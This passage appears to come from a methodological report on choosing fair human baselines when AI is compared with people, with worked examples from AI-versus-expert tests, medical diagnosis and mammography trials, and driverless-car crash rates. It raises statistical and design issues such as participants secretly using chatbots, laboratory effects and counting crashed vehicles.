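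A better check is to offer a random half of the participants a bonus for results. If they do no better than the rest, lack of motivation probably wasn't a serious problem, provided that the groups are large enough. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the check could miss an effect as large as the one in the US schools. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group. Researchers can rarely recruit that many experts, so they should offer everyone a bonus instead of trying to prove that it is unnecessary.

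### Counting only the best attempt

Using the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline makes up for some weaknesses in elicitation, because one expert's bad week can't lower the baseline if another expert does well. But it also sets the baseline above a typical expert's performance, and the more experts attempt a problem, the higher its baseline tends to be.

Each expert made one attempt, so the eight winning attempts came from eight different people. The efficiency measure is even stricter because it uses whichever expert reached each score with the least computing time, so it can combine one person's fast start with another's strong finish.

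All this makes Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold lead over experts more impressive. It also means that a model could fall below the baseline and still do better than most participants. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best attempts, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 1.78. Calling that result "below expert level" would be misleading, because the interval includes 1 and the average expert was also below this baseline.

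The size of the lead also depends on which outcome is measured. Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.31. It reached the experts' level much faster than they did but finished only a little ahead of them.

For a claim about typical experts, the baseline should be the average of all the human attempts, and the paper would be more useful if it reported both that average and the best human attempt. To compare the best human attempt with the model's best, testers could give the model as many attempts as there were experts and select its best one in the same way.

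### When the same conditions are unfair

Giving people and AI identical conditions can put one of them at a disadvantage. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to this problem in his 2020 paper *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right word but slipped. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface.

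Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer:

- Give the machine the limits that people have, such as blurred vision.
- Give people the limits that the machine has, such as a fixed list of answers.
- Give each a different version of the task, suited to what it can do.

Limiting people to a machine's choice of labels helped to explain an odd mistake. Some image classifiers confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would describe the patterns that way, but the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the participants picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict.

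Test material designed for one side can distort a comparison between people and machines. People can recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece becomes slightly too small, and then their accuracy drops sharply. The accuracy of image classifiers fell gradually on the same pieces, but researchers had selected those pieces by testing people. When Christina Funke and others selected pieces by testing a classifier, its accuracy dropped sharply too, so the gradual decline did not establish that classifiers see in a fundamentally different way. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also warns that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons.

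Identical conditions can also be unfair to people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. A person who answers 1,000 questions in one sitting will probably do worse towards the end. Splitting the questions into several sessions would give a better estimate of what people can do, unless the claim is about work that people do in one long session.

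When an office is choosing between its staff and an AI, the test should keep some of the limits on how well staff perform. If caseworkers misread scanned letters because their screens are too small, those mistakes belong in the status-quo baseline. For the capable-human baseline, the caseworkers should have proper screens. The office should measure both baselines, because new screens may cost much less than the AI.

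People who dislike a result can always blame the conditions, so they should have to test that explanation. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, which might have been the only reason they don't learn it. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language from a young age. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone argues that this made a much better case that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language, because the difference remained after the obvious obstacle was gone.

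### Giving people more help than they have at work

Giving participants more time and help than they have at work can make the baseline too high for some claims. Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworkers an hour for each test file and a legal adviser to consult, and they get 94% right. In their ordinary work they have 15 minutes and no adviser, and they get 83% right. An AI that gets 85% right is nine points below the test score but would improve the office's actual decisions by two points. The 94% is a fair estimate of what the staff could do with more time and support, but it is too high a baseline for deciding whether to replace current practice.

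TasteVal's human participants had more support than everyday researchers in some ways and less in others. Few researchers get up to 16 paid hours to read about a problem before they start, or have a coder always available to run whatever they propose. But participants who normally use AI to plan experiments had to work without it. The baseline suits the question of whether a model designs experiments better than a well-prepared person working alone, but it would be a poor estimate of what a laboratory achieves now, when its staff can use AI too.

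Researchers can test people both with their usual tools and with better ones. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much the organisation could gain by giving its staff better tools. The organisation can then compare that with the gain from using the AI.

### Participants who secretly use AI

A human baseline is contaminated if participants ask an AI for the answers. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. A follow-up study found a rate of about 30% among workers who had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that rate by about half. The rate may be lower on other tasks, since summaries are easy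 to hand to a chatbot, but it may also have risen since 2023 because AI can now answer many more kinds of question.

The effect on the baseline depends on how good the AI is. Suppose people alone get *H* percent right, the AI gets *A* percent right, and a share *s* of participants copy its answers. The measured human score is then

*H* + *s*(*A* − *H*)

and the AI's apparent lead is

(1 − *s*)(*A* − *H*)

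When participants copy answers from the AI under test, the measured gap between people and the AI shrinks. If people get 70% right on their own, the AI gets 85% and 30% of participants copy it, the baseline rises to 74.5% and the AI's lead falls from 15 points to 10.5. If the AI gets only 60%, the same copying lowers the baseline to 67% and the AI trails by 7 points instead of 10. People who use a different AI, or who check an AI's answers and correct some of them, could move the baseline further.

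A baseline that uses the best individual is especially vulnerable to participants using AI. If 30% of participants use it, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. When the AI is much better than people at the task, a participant who copies from it will probably get the top score and be counted as the "best human".

Paying for results can encourage participants to use chatbots, because it rewards cheating as well as effort. Attention checks won't prevent this, since an AI can pass most of them. Testers can record pasted text and look for long answers that appear implausibly fast, but a participant can read a chatbot's reply on a phone and retype it slowly. Older human scores avoid the problem because the statisticians who entered the 2016 competition, for example, couldn't have asked a chatbot to write their scripts.

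For a new test, supervision is the most reliable protection against cheating. If testing everyone in person would cost too much, testers can randomly assign some people to take the test under supervision and the rest to take it at home. A large gap between the two groups would suggest cheating, although distractions or slower computers at home could also contribute to it. Kang and colleagues ran their experiment with 100 people online and 20 in person, so a supervised group is practical even for a fairly small study.

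## Comparing AI with doctors

Researchers compare AI with doctors in three main ways. They give both the same written cases, show both the same medical images, or run trials that use AI in the care of some patients but not others. Written cases are furthest from ordinary practice and trials are closest. But most trials compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, so they rarely show whether the AI is better than a doctor.

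### Microsoft's test on published cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case conferences, in which doctors work through the story of a real patient whose illness was hard to identify. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of these into a test for Microsoft. Doctors and AI systems had to investigate each patient step by step instead of reading the whole story at once:

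1. They read two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions or order tests. A language model with access to the full article reveals only the findings that match each request, and makes up a plausible result if the article has none.
3. They commit to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model compares their answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five, which means that treatment would be much the same, counts as correct.

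The researchers also estimated the cost of the tests, to discourage anyone from ordering everything.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play the roles of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of the most likely diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the system got 79.9% of cases right at about $2,400 per case. Its most accurate version got 85.5% right at about $7,200. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, got 19.9% right at about $3,000 per case, and the best of them got 41%.

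Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases range across all of medicine. They wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves, so they did not allow search engines, language models, textbooks or help from colleagues. Their other reasons for banning search engines were that the articles are online, so a search could turn up the answer, and that some search engines now show AI-written summaries.

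Those are sensible reasons to test doctors unaided, but doing so sets the baseline too low for a claim that AI diagnoses better than doctors do in practice. A family doctor with a difficult case can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, and they discount the result further because Microsoft was testing its own product. The doctors had no time limit, but they also had a reason to hurry because the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

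Two other objections are weaker. One is that MAI-DxO imitates a panel while each doctor worked alone, but o3 with a simple prompt and no panel still got 78.6% right. The other is that the models might have memorised the articles during training, but MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, which were the only ones the doctors attempted. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

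In Microsoft's 2026 test, references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which gives some idea of how much the ban on tools mattered. The AI scored 83%, so references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The AI still had a large lead over generalists, but the test doesn't show how it would compare with the right specialist for each case.

Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare such systems with one doctor or with a hospital team. On these cases a team would be almost impossible to beat on accuracy, because the published diagnosis is usually the one the patient's own doctors eventually reached. An AI could improve on that team only by reaching the diagnosis sooner, more cheaply or with less discomfort for the patient.

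The cases included no healthy patients and nobody with a trivial illness, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 people who see a family doctor about a cough has a rare lung disease, and the rest have minor infections. A doctor who always assumed an infection would be right 99.9% of the time, but would misdiagnose every published case of that disease. The test is good evidence that AI can solve difficult diagnostic puzzles, but much weaker evidence about how well it would diagnose the patients a clinic usually sees.

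### Doctors with their usual references

Researchers can safely let doctors search the web if the cases have never been published. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 generalist doctors on six unpublished cases. Half the doctors had their usual references, such as web search and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half also had OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders gave points for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and sensible next steps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the two-point difference between the groups was well within chance.

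In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues later gave those six cases to a newer model, o1-preview. They also gave it five cases about managing a patient's treatment, which other doctors had already attempted. The table shows median scores.

| | Diagnosis (six cases) | Management (five cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 74% | 34% |
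| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

The doctors had ordinary tools, so this comparison is a better guide than Microsoft's first test to how AI compares with a working generalist. On management, o1-preview scored an estimated 48 points higher than doctors using their usual references (95% interval 38 to 59). On diagnosis it scored 20 points higher, but the interval runs from just below zero to 41. With only six cases, one or two unusual ones could change the result.

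The scoring may also have favoured the AI. Brodeur and colleagues graded o1-preview's answers themselves but took the doctors' scores from earlier experiments, so a difference in strictness between graders would look like a difference between AI and doctors. The scoring also gave points for listing evidence, which rewards thorough writing. On a separate set of 20 teaching cases, o1-preview got a perfect score for written reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, and senior doctors did so in 28 of 80. But the researchers found no significant difference in how many dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed each had listed. These cases therefore support a much weaker claim about catching emergencies than about writing clear notes.

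### Real emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior internal medicine doctors worked from the same text, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
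|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, from a nurse's notes | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the AI was right about nine more of them than the better doctor was. By the time they were admitted, its lead was only two patients, too few to mean much. The comparison therefore favours the AI most clearly when little information is available.

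The graders were two other doctors, who did not know which lists came from the AI. The researchers put all the lists into the same format, and when asked to guess the source, the graders nearly always answered "can't tell". Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' 2024 draft, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reports that these two doctors had also set the right answers, after reading each patient's whole record, including later visits. This is a stronger reference standard than an opinion formed on the day, but it still depends on what the hospital investigated, so an illness that nobody tested for could not be the right answer.

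These were real patients with untidy records, which is an advance on teaching cases. But the two doctors gave second opinions from the written record without examining anyone, and they specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. From the second stage onwards, the text also included the treating doctor's reasoning, so the AI was adding to a human doctor's work, and its 72.4% doesn't show what it would have achieved without that doctor.

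The sample also left out patients the hospital sent home. Deciding who can safely leave is a large part of emergency medicine, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency and immediate treatment than on the exact diagnosis. The published version of the paper dropped "superhuman" from its title. It is more accurate to say that the AI gave better second opinions on admitted patients than two internists did.

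### Sensitivity and specificity

Medical images are easier to compare than diagnostic reasoning, because a reader often has only one decision to make. In breast screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Two numbers describe how well a reader does this:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader correctly flags.
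- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears.

A radiologist can raise sensitivity by recalling more people, but this lowers specificity. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a study of 2.5 million American mammograms in which sensitivity rose from 71.4% in 1996 to 83.8% in 2004, while specificity fell from 93.6% to 91.7%. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. Radiologists in 2004 would have found about six more of those cancers than radiologists in 1996, and recalled about 190 more healthy women, or roughly 30 for each extra cancer.

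An AI with a sensitivity of 78% would find more cancers than the 1996 radiologists and fewer than the 2004 radiologists. Judging whether it is better or worse than either group also requires its specificity. One fair method is to set the AI's threshold so that its specificity matches the radiologists', then compare sensitivities. Researchers should choose the threshold using other images before the test, since picking the best one afterwards would overstate the AI's performance.

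Many papers report the area under the curve, or AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* lists four AI systems whose AUCs on Norwegian screening data all fall between 0.921 and 0.928. AUC is useful for comparing one AI with another. But a screening programme has to choose a score above which it recalls women, and the AUC doesn't show how many cancers the AI would miss at that threshold.

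### How the laboratory changes radiologists' results

In a reader study, radiologists interpret a fixed set of images outside their normal practice. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues tested whether such studies reflect how radiologists perform in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They had differed less from one another in the clinic and, on average, had performed significantly better there, so a laboratory baseline would have understated how well these radiologists did in practice.

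In another experiment, radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in a laboratory session. Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers usually enrich a reader study by adding extra cases of disease. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the hospital's 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in the laboratory, where half showed cancer.

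| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists found 70% of these cancers at work and 88% in the laboratory, so an AI that found 80% would do better than they did at work but worse than they did in the laboratory.

Part of the explanation is probably that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. A fixed AI model gives the same mammogram the same score however many cancers came before it, so an enriched test can raise human sensitivity without changing the AI's. But in the laboratory, misses fell by 18 points while false alarms rose by only seven, which could be chance, so the radiologists may also have been searching more carefully. They knew they were in a study, and Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of knowing this from the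 effect of seeing more cancers. Radiologists had also overlooked some of the 50 cancers in earlier years, so the 30% miss rate is not an estimate of how many cancers ordinary screening misses.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest why the two results conflict. The radiologists studied by Gur and colleagues had computer aids in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which might explain why they performed better in the clinic. Soh and colleagues gave ten Australian readers the same information in the clinic and in the test, and the readers' overall scores tended to be higher in the test. Agreement between test and clinic was moderate, and was lowest when readers could not see the woman's earlier mammograms.

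Their design also has a weakness. Half of the readers' test sets included twenty cancers, ten that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed. Experienced readers catch more than half of the cancers they see, so those sets contained an unusually high share of misses. If some of those misses were bad luck, readers would do better on a second look even if the laboratory had no effect.

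The three experiments don't support a standard correction for laboratory scores. A hospital that wants a status-quo baseline could follow Evans and colleagues and hide known cases in its radiologists' normal work, with safeguards to keep fictitious patients out of the official records. The AI should then read the same cases.

### Who decides the right answer

A reader study also needs a reference standard. In medicine this is usually the judgment of a panel of doctors, a biopsy (a pathologist's examination of tissue from the patient), or follow-up to see who later develops the disease. Changing the standard can reverse the result of the comparison.

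Suppose 100 women in a test have cancer, and a panel of experts can see 90 of the cancers on the images. A radiologist finds 75, all among the panel's 90. An AI finds 80, made up of 72 of the panel's 90 and eight that the panel missed. If the standard is the panel's judgment, the radiologist's sensitivity is 75 out of 90, or 83%, and the AI's is 72 out of 90, or 80%, with its other eight counted as false alarms. If the standard is follow-up, the radiologist's sensitivity is 75% and the AI's is 80%.

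Biopsy is more reliable than opinion, but doctors only take a biopsy when someone suspects a problem. If the radiologists in a study decided who had a biopsy, cancers that only the AI flagged would go unconfirmed. Follow-up finds many of these cancers later. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) used both methods, with a test that included 30 women whose cancer was confirmed in the laboratory and 170 who were still free of cancer two years later. But follow-up introduces a different error, because a tumour that grew after the mammogram looks like one that the reader missed.

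Norwegian data show that a comparison between AI and radiologists depends heavily on which cancers it includes. The newest version of one commercial AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. A test that used only screen-detected cancers could never show the AI finding more cancers than the radiologists, who by definition found them all. If interval cancers make up a quarter of the total, the radiologists' sensitivity is 75%, and the AI gives its highest score to about 81% of the cancers. The higher figure doesn't show that the AI decides better, because a high score isn't a decision to recall someone, and radiologists would also find more cancers if they could flag as many women.

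### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial offers some of the strongest evidence about AI in ordinary care. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

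| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. The result narrowly met that standard, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

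MASAI compares two ways of organising radiologists' work. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show that the AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist, or that it could work alone. The AI may have helped by marking tumours that radiologists would have overlooked, by flagging suspicious examinations, or both. When radiologists open an examination with a score of 10, they know that cancer is more likely than usual, and the experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that they would then miss a smaller share of cancers. How the AI helped matters far more to a company that wants to remove the radiologist than to a screening programme that only has to choose between the two systems.

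The sensitivity figures need some care too. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. For the standard group, that is about

5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74%

Random assignment should have given the two groups almost the same rate of cancer, but known cancers totaled 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. Some of the difference may be chance. If the standard group also had 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, its radiologists found only 63% of them, and the human baseline of 73.8% is too high.

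Alternatively, some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. The others might have surfaced at a later screening, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Longer follow-up could settle much of this, since earlier detection should lead to fewer cancers in later rounds and overdiagnosis should not.

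### Other ways of adding AI to care

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI had a different job. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither of the two had flagged it. This found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but a third human reader might also have helped, so comparing the AI with a third human reader would be a fairer test of a claim about AI.

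The EDITH trial in Britain comes closer to comparing AI with a radiologist. It tests whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the AI does as well as the second radiologist, that will be strong evidence that it can do that job, but it won't show that the AI can do the first reader's job, because one radiologist will still be there to catch its mistakes.

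In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out women at high risk of breast cancer whose mammograms had looked normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure". Much of that benefit presumably came from the MRI, which finds tumours that mammograms miss. To show that AI chooses women better than doctors do, a trial would have to give the same number of scans to women whom doctors had chosen.

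Trials of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, show how much the human baseline can vary. Sánchez describes two trials of software that points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. With AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second. Doctors with AI in the second trial therefore found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than doctors without AI in the first. The patients differed, so these figures don't show which doctors were better, but they do show why a result with AI from one hospital can't be compared with a human figure from another.

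AI may also change the people it is compared with. In a study of 19 experienced specialists, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients examined without AI before their clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. Margondai and colleagues note that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the result, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. Until someone settles the question, evaluators should measure doctors' unaided performance before a hospital introduces AI. If AI-assisted doctors found adenomas in 35% of patients, their gain would be about seven points over the earlier figure and 13 over the later one.

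### Language models in clinics

There is much less evidence about language models in live care. Sánchez's review, based on searches of four databases in July and August 2026, includes only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, Goh and colleagues' experiment with six written cases. One author chose the studies, so the review may have missed some. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against the JAMA essay took place in working clinics, but the AI tool there improved clinical notes without reducing treatment failures.

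That result could mean that better notes don't help patients, or that the benefit was too small to detect. If an AI tool reduced treatment failures from 5% of patients to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. Studies that score diagnoses on written cases need far fewer participants, which helps to explain why researchers have published so many of them.

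The findings on written cases also don't automatically apply to doctors using a model. In Goh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored 92% alone but raised doctors' scores by only two points. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI. A clinic that plans to give doctors a language model therefore needs to test the doctors with it, including on cases where the model is wrong.

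### Choosing which doctors to compare with

Doctors can differ more from one another than AI differs from the average doctor. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarises a study of 123 American radiologists whose sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Some of that range is luck, because each radiologist read an average of only 292 diagnostic mammograms, few of which would have shown cancer. Routine screening has the same problem. In AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, the biostatistician Diana Miglioretti notes that American radiologists may read as few as 480 mammograms a year, which could include only two cancers. An evaluator should combine many radiologists' results before calling any figure typical.

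Specialists do better than generalists on average, but not by a huge margin. In a comparison that AuntMinnie reported, breast imaging specialists found 2.5 cancers per 1,000 screening examinations and general radiologists found 2.0, and both groups recalled nearly the same share of women. An AI that found 2.2 with the same recall rate would improve a service run by generalists but worsen one run by specialists. Years of practice are a less reliable guide to skill than specialization. HealthDay reported that radiologists with more years of practice had fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, so "experienced radiologists" could be a high baseline for specificity and a low one for sensitivity.

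The number of readers matters as well. If two radiologists each had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, made independent errors, and recalled any woman whom either of them flagged, together they would reach

1 − 0.25² = 94% sensitivity and 0.96² = 92% specificity

Real pairs of radiologists detect far fewer than 94% of cancers. The German screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% despite double reading. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the images or had not yet developed, and two radiologists often miss the same subtle tumour. Readers also discuss disagreements before recalling a woman, which reduces false positives but can miss a cancer that only one of them spotted. A developer should therefore measure the accuracy of the pairs a programme actually uses rather than calculate it from single readers' results.

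The right baseline depends on when the AI will work, because different doctors may read scans by day and by night. Radiologists can read screening mammograms in office hours, but emergency scans arrive all night. Suppose a hospital has trainees read the night scans. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a 2026 reader study, trainees had a sensitivity of 53.3%, compared with 72.2% for radiologists with up to ten years in their post. If the hospital's readers performed like those in the study, an AI with a sensitivity of 65% might be a useful stopgap at night but a poor replacement for radiologists during the day. The study covered only mammograms, so the hospital would need its own figures for emergency scans, and the night cases may also be harder.

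Radiologists' performance can also change as they work through a batch of images. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian mammogram readings and found that both correct and mistaken recalls became rarer later in a batch. That looks more like a change in the threshold for recall than a simple loss of skill. An evaluator who tested radiologists only on the first few images of a batch would overestimate how often they recall patients, both correctly and mistakenly.

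### What care patients would otherwise get

Patients who can't see a doctor need a different baseline from those who can. Nori and colleagues suggest that AI diagnosis could help most where doctors are scarce, and there the alternative may be a long wait or no diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its work. In 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The trial compared these figures with targets agreed in advance, so it shows that the system met a standard, but not that it did better than the patients' usual care.

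That further comparison would have to account for how many people get tested. Suppose a district has 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have the eye disease. Specialists detect 95% of the cases they examine, but only half of the 1,000 people see one, so they find about 48 cases. If family doctors offered the AI test and 90% of people took it, the AI would flag about 78 people with the disease, more than the specialists find despite its lower sensitivity. It would also flag about 75 people without the disease.

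Those 153 people still have to see a specialist for confirmation and treatment. If they all go, the specialists will confirm about 75 cases instead of the present 48, and will see 153 people instead of 500. But if only half go, the specialists will confirm about 37 cases, fewer than the district finds now.

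## Building a crash-rate baseline for human drivers

Driving has better records of human performance than medicine or combat. US police report millions of crashes a year, and government agencies estimate how many miles people drive, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile. This rate is a status-quo baseline because it includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers as well as careful ones.

The best-studied comparison is of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published another in July 2026. Both found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do, but their human baselines for San Francisco differ widely.

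The calculation needs only four numbers:

rate ratio = (AI's crashes ÷ AI's miles) / (people's crashes ÷ people's miles)

The main difficulty is counting the same kind of crash on the same kind of road for human drivers and automated vehicles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles driven is better than counting crashes alone, but doesn't by itself make a comparison valid. In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) offer fifteen recommendations for such studies, covering how to align the two sets of data, what to disclose and how far to generalise. The working group included staff from Waymo, IIHS, insurers and universities.

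When researchers can't remove a bias, one recommendation is that they test how much the result depends on it, or choose the assumption that makes the automated car look less safe. This is a sensible rule for a company that wants the public to trust its cars, although several such assumptions together can make the cars look much less safe than they are.

### Choosing which crashes to count

| Outcome | Advantage | Main problem |
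|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Many events, so results come quickly | Almost no human records |
| Police-reported crash | Every state keeps records | Many crashes go unreported, and states have different rules |
| Any injury | Closer to what people care about | About a third go unreported |
| Airbag deployment | Means the same in every city | Misses many crashes that hurt pedestrians and cyclists |
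| Serious injury or death | Matters most | Rare, so it takes many miles to measure |

*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) advises against using police-reported crashes to judge safety. It cites national estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with non-fatal injuries, are not reported to the police. California's database can also omit property-damage crashes that the police did report.

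### Counting vehicles instead of crashes

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same record as either of them. If researchers compare its one crash per 100 miles with the population's one crash per 200, the robotaxi will seem twice as dangerous as a human driver.

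The same error is easy to make with national figures. According to Waymo, US police reported 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, while Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would seem to crash 32% more often than people by the first figure and 24% less often by the second. Only the second comparison is valid, because the fleet's rate also counts crashed vehicles.

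Government summaries usually list crashes, so the wrong figure is often the easiest to find. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human baseline as about 2.1 crashes per million miles. That figure is correct for crashes but too low to compare with a fleet's crash rate, and using it would make the fleet look worse than it is.

Researchers should also avoid miles per crash, which can hide large differences. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash prevents 25% of crashes, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 prevents 50%, even though both add 250,000 miles.

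### Finding the miles and matching the roads

Waymo's cars record where they drive, but for human drivers, researchers rely on official mileage estimates. They can divide these estimates by area and road type, but usually not by time of day or the driver's condition, so they can't easily calculate a baseline for sober, alert drivers.

Human crash rates depend a good deal on the type of road. In the five urban areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied, vehicles were in injury crashes 1.7 to 2.8 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Waymo's early service used only surface streets, so comparing it with the lower average human rate for all roads would have made its cars look worse than they were. Comparing a fleet that drives only on freeways with the same average would make the fleet look better than it is. Vehicle type matters less, since including trucks and motorcycles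 lowers the national rate by about 5%.

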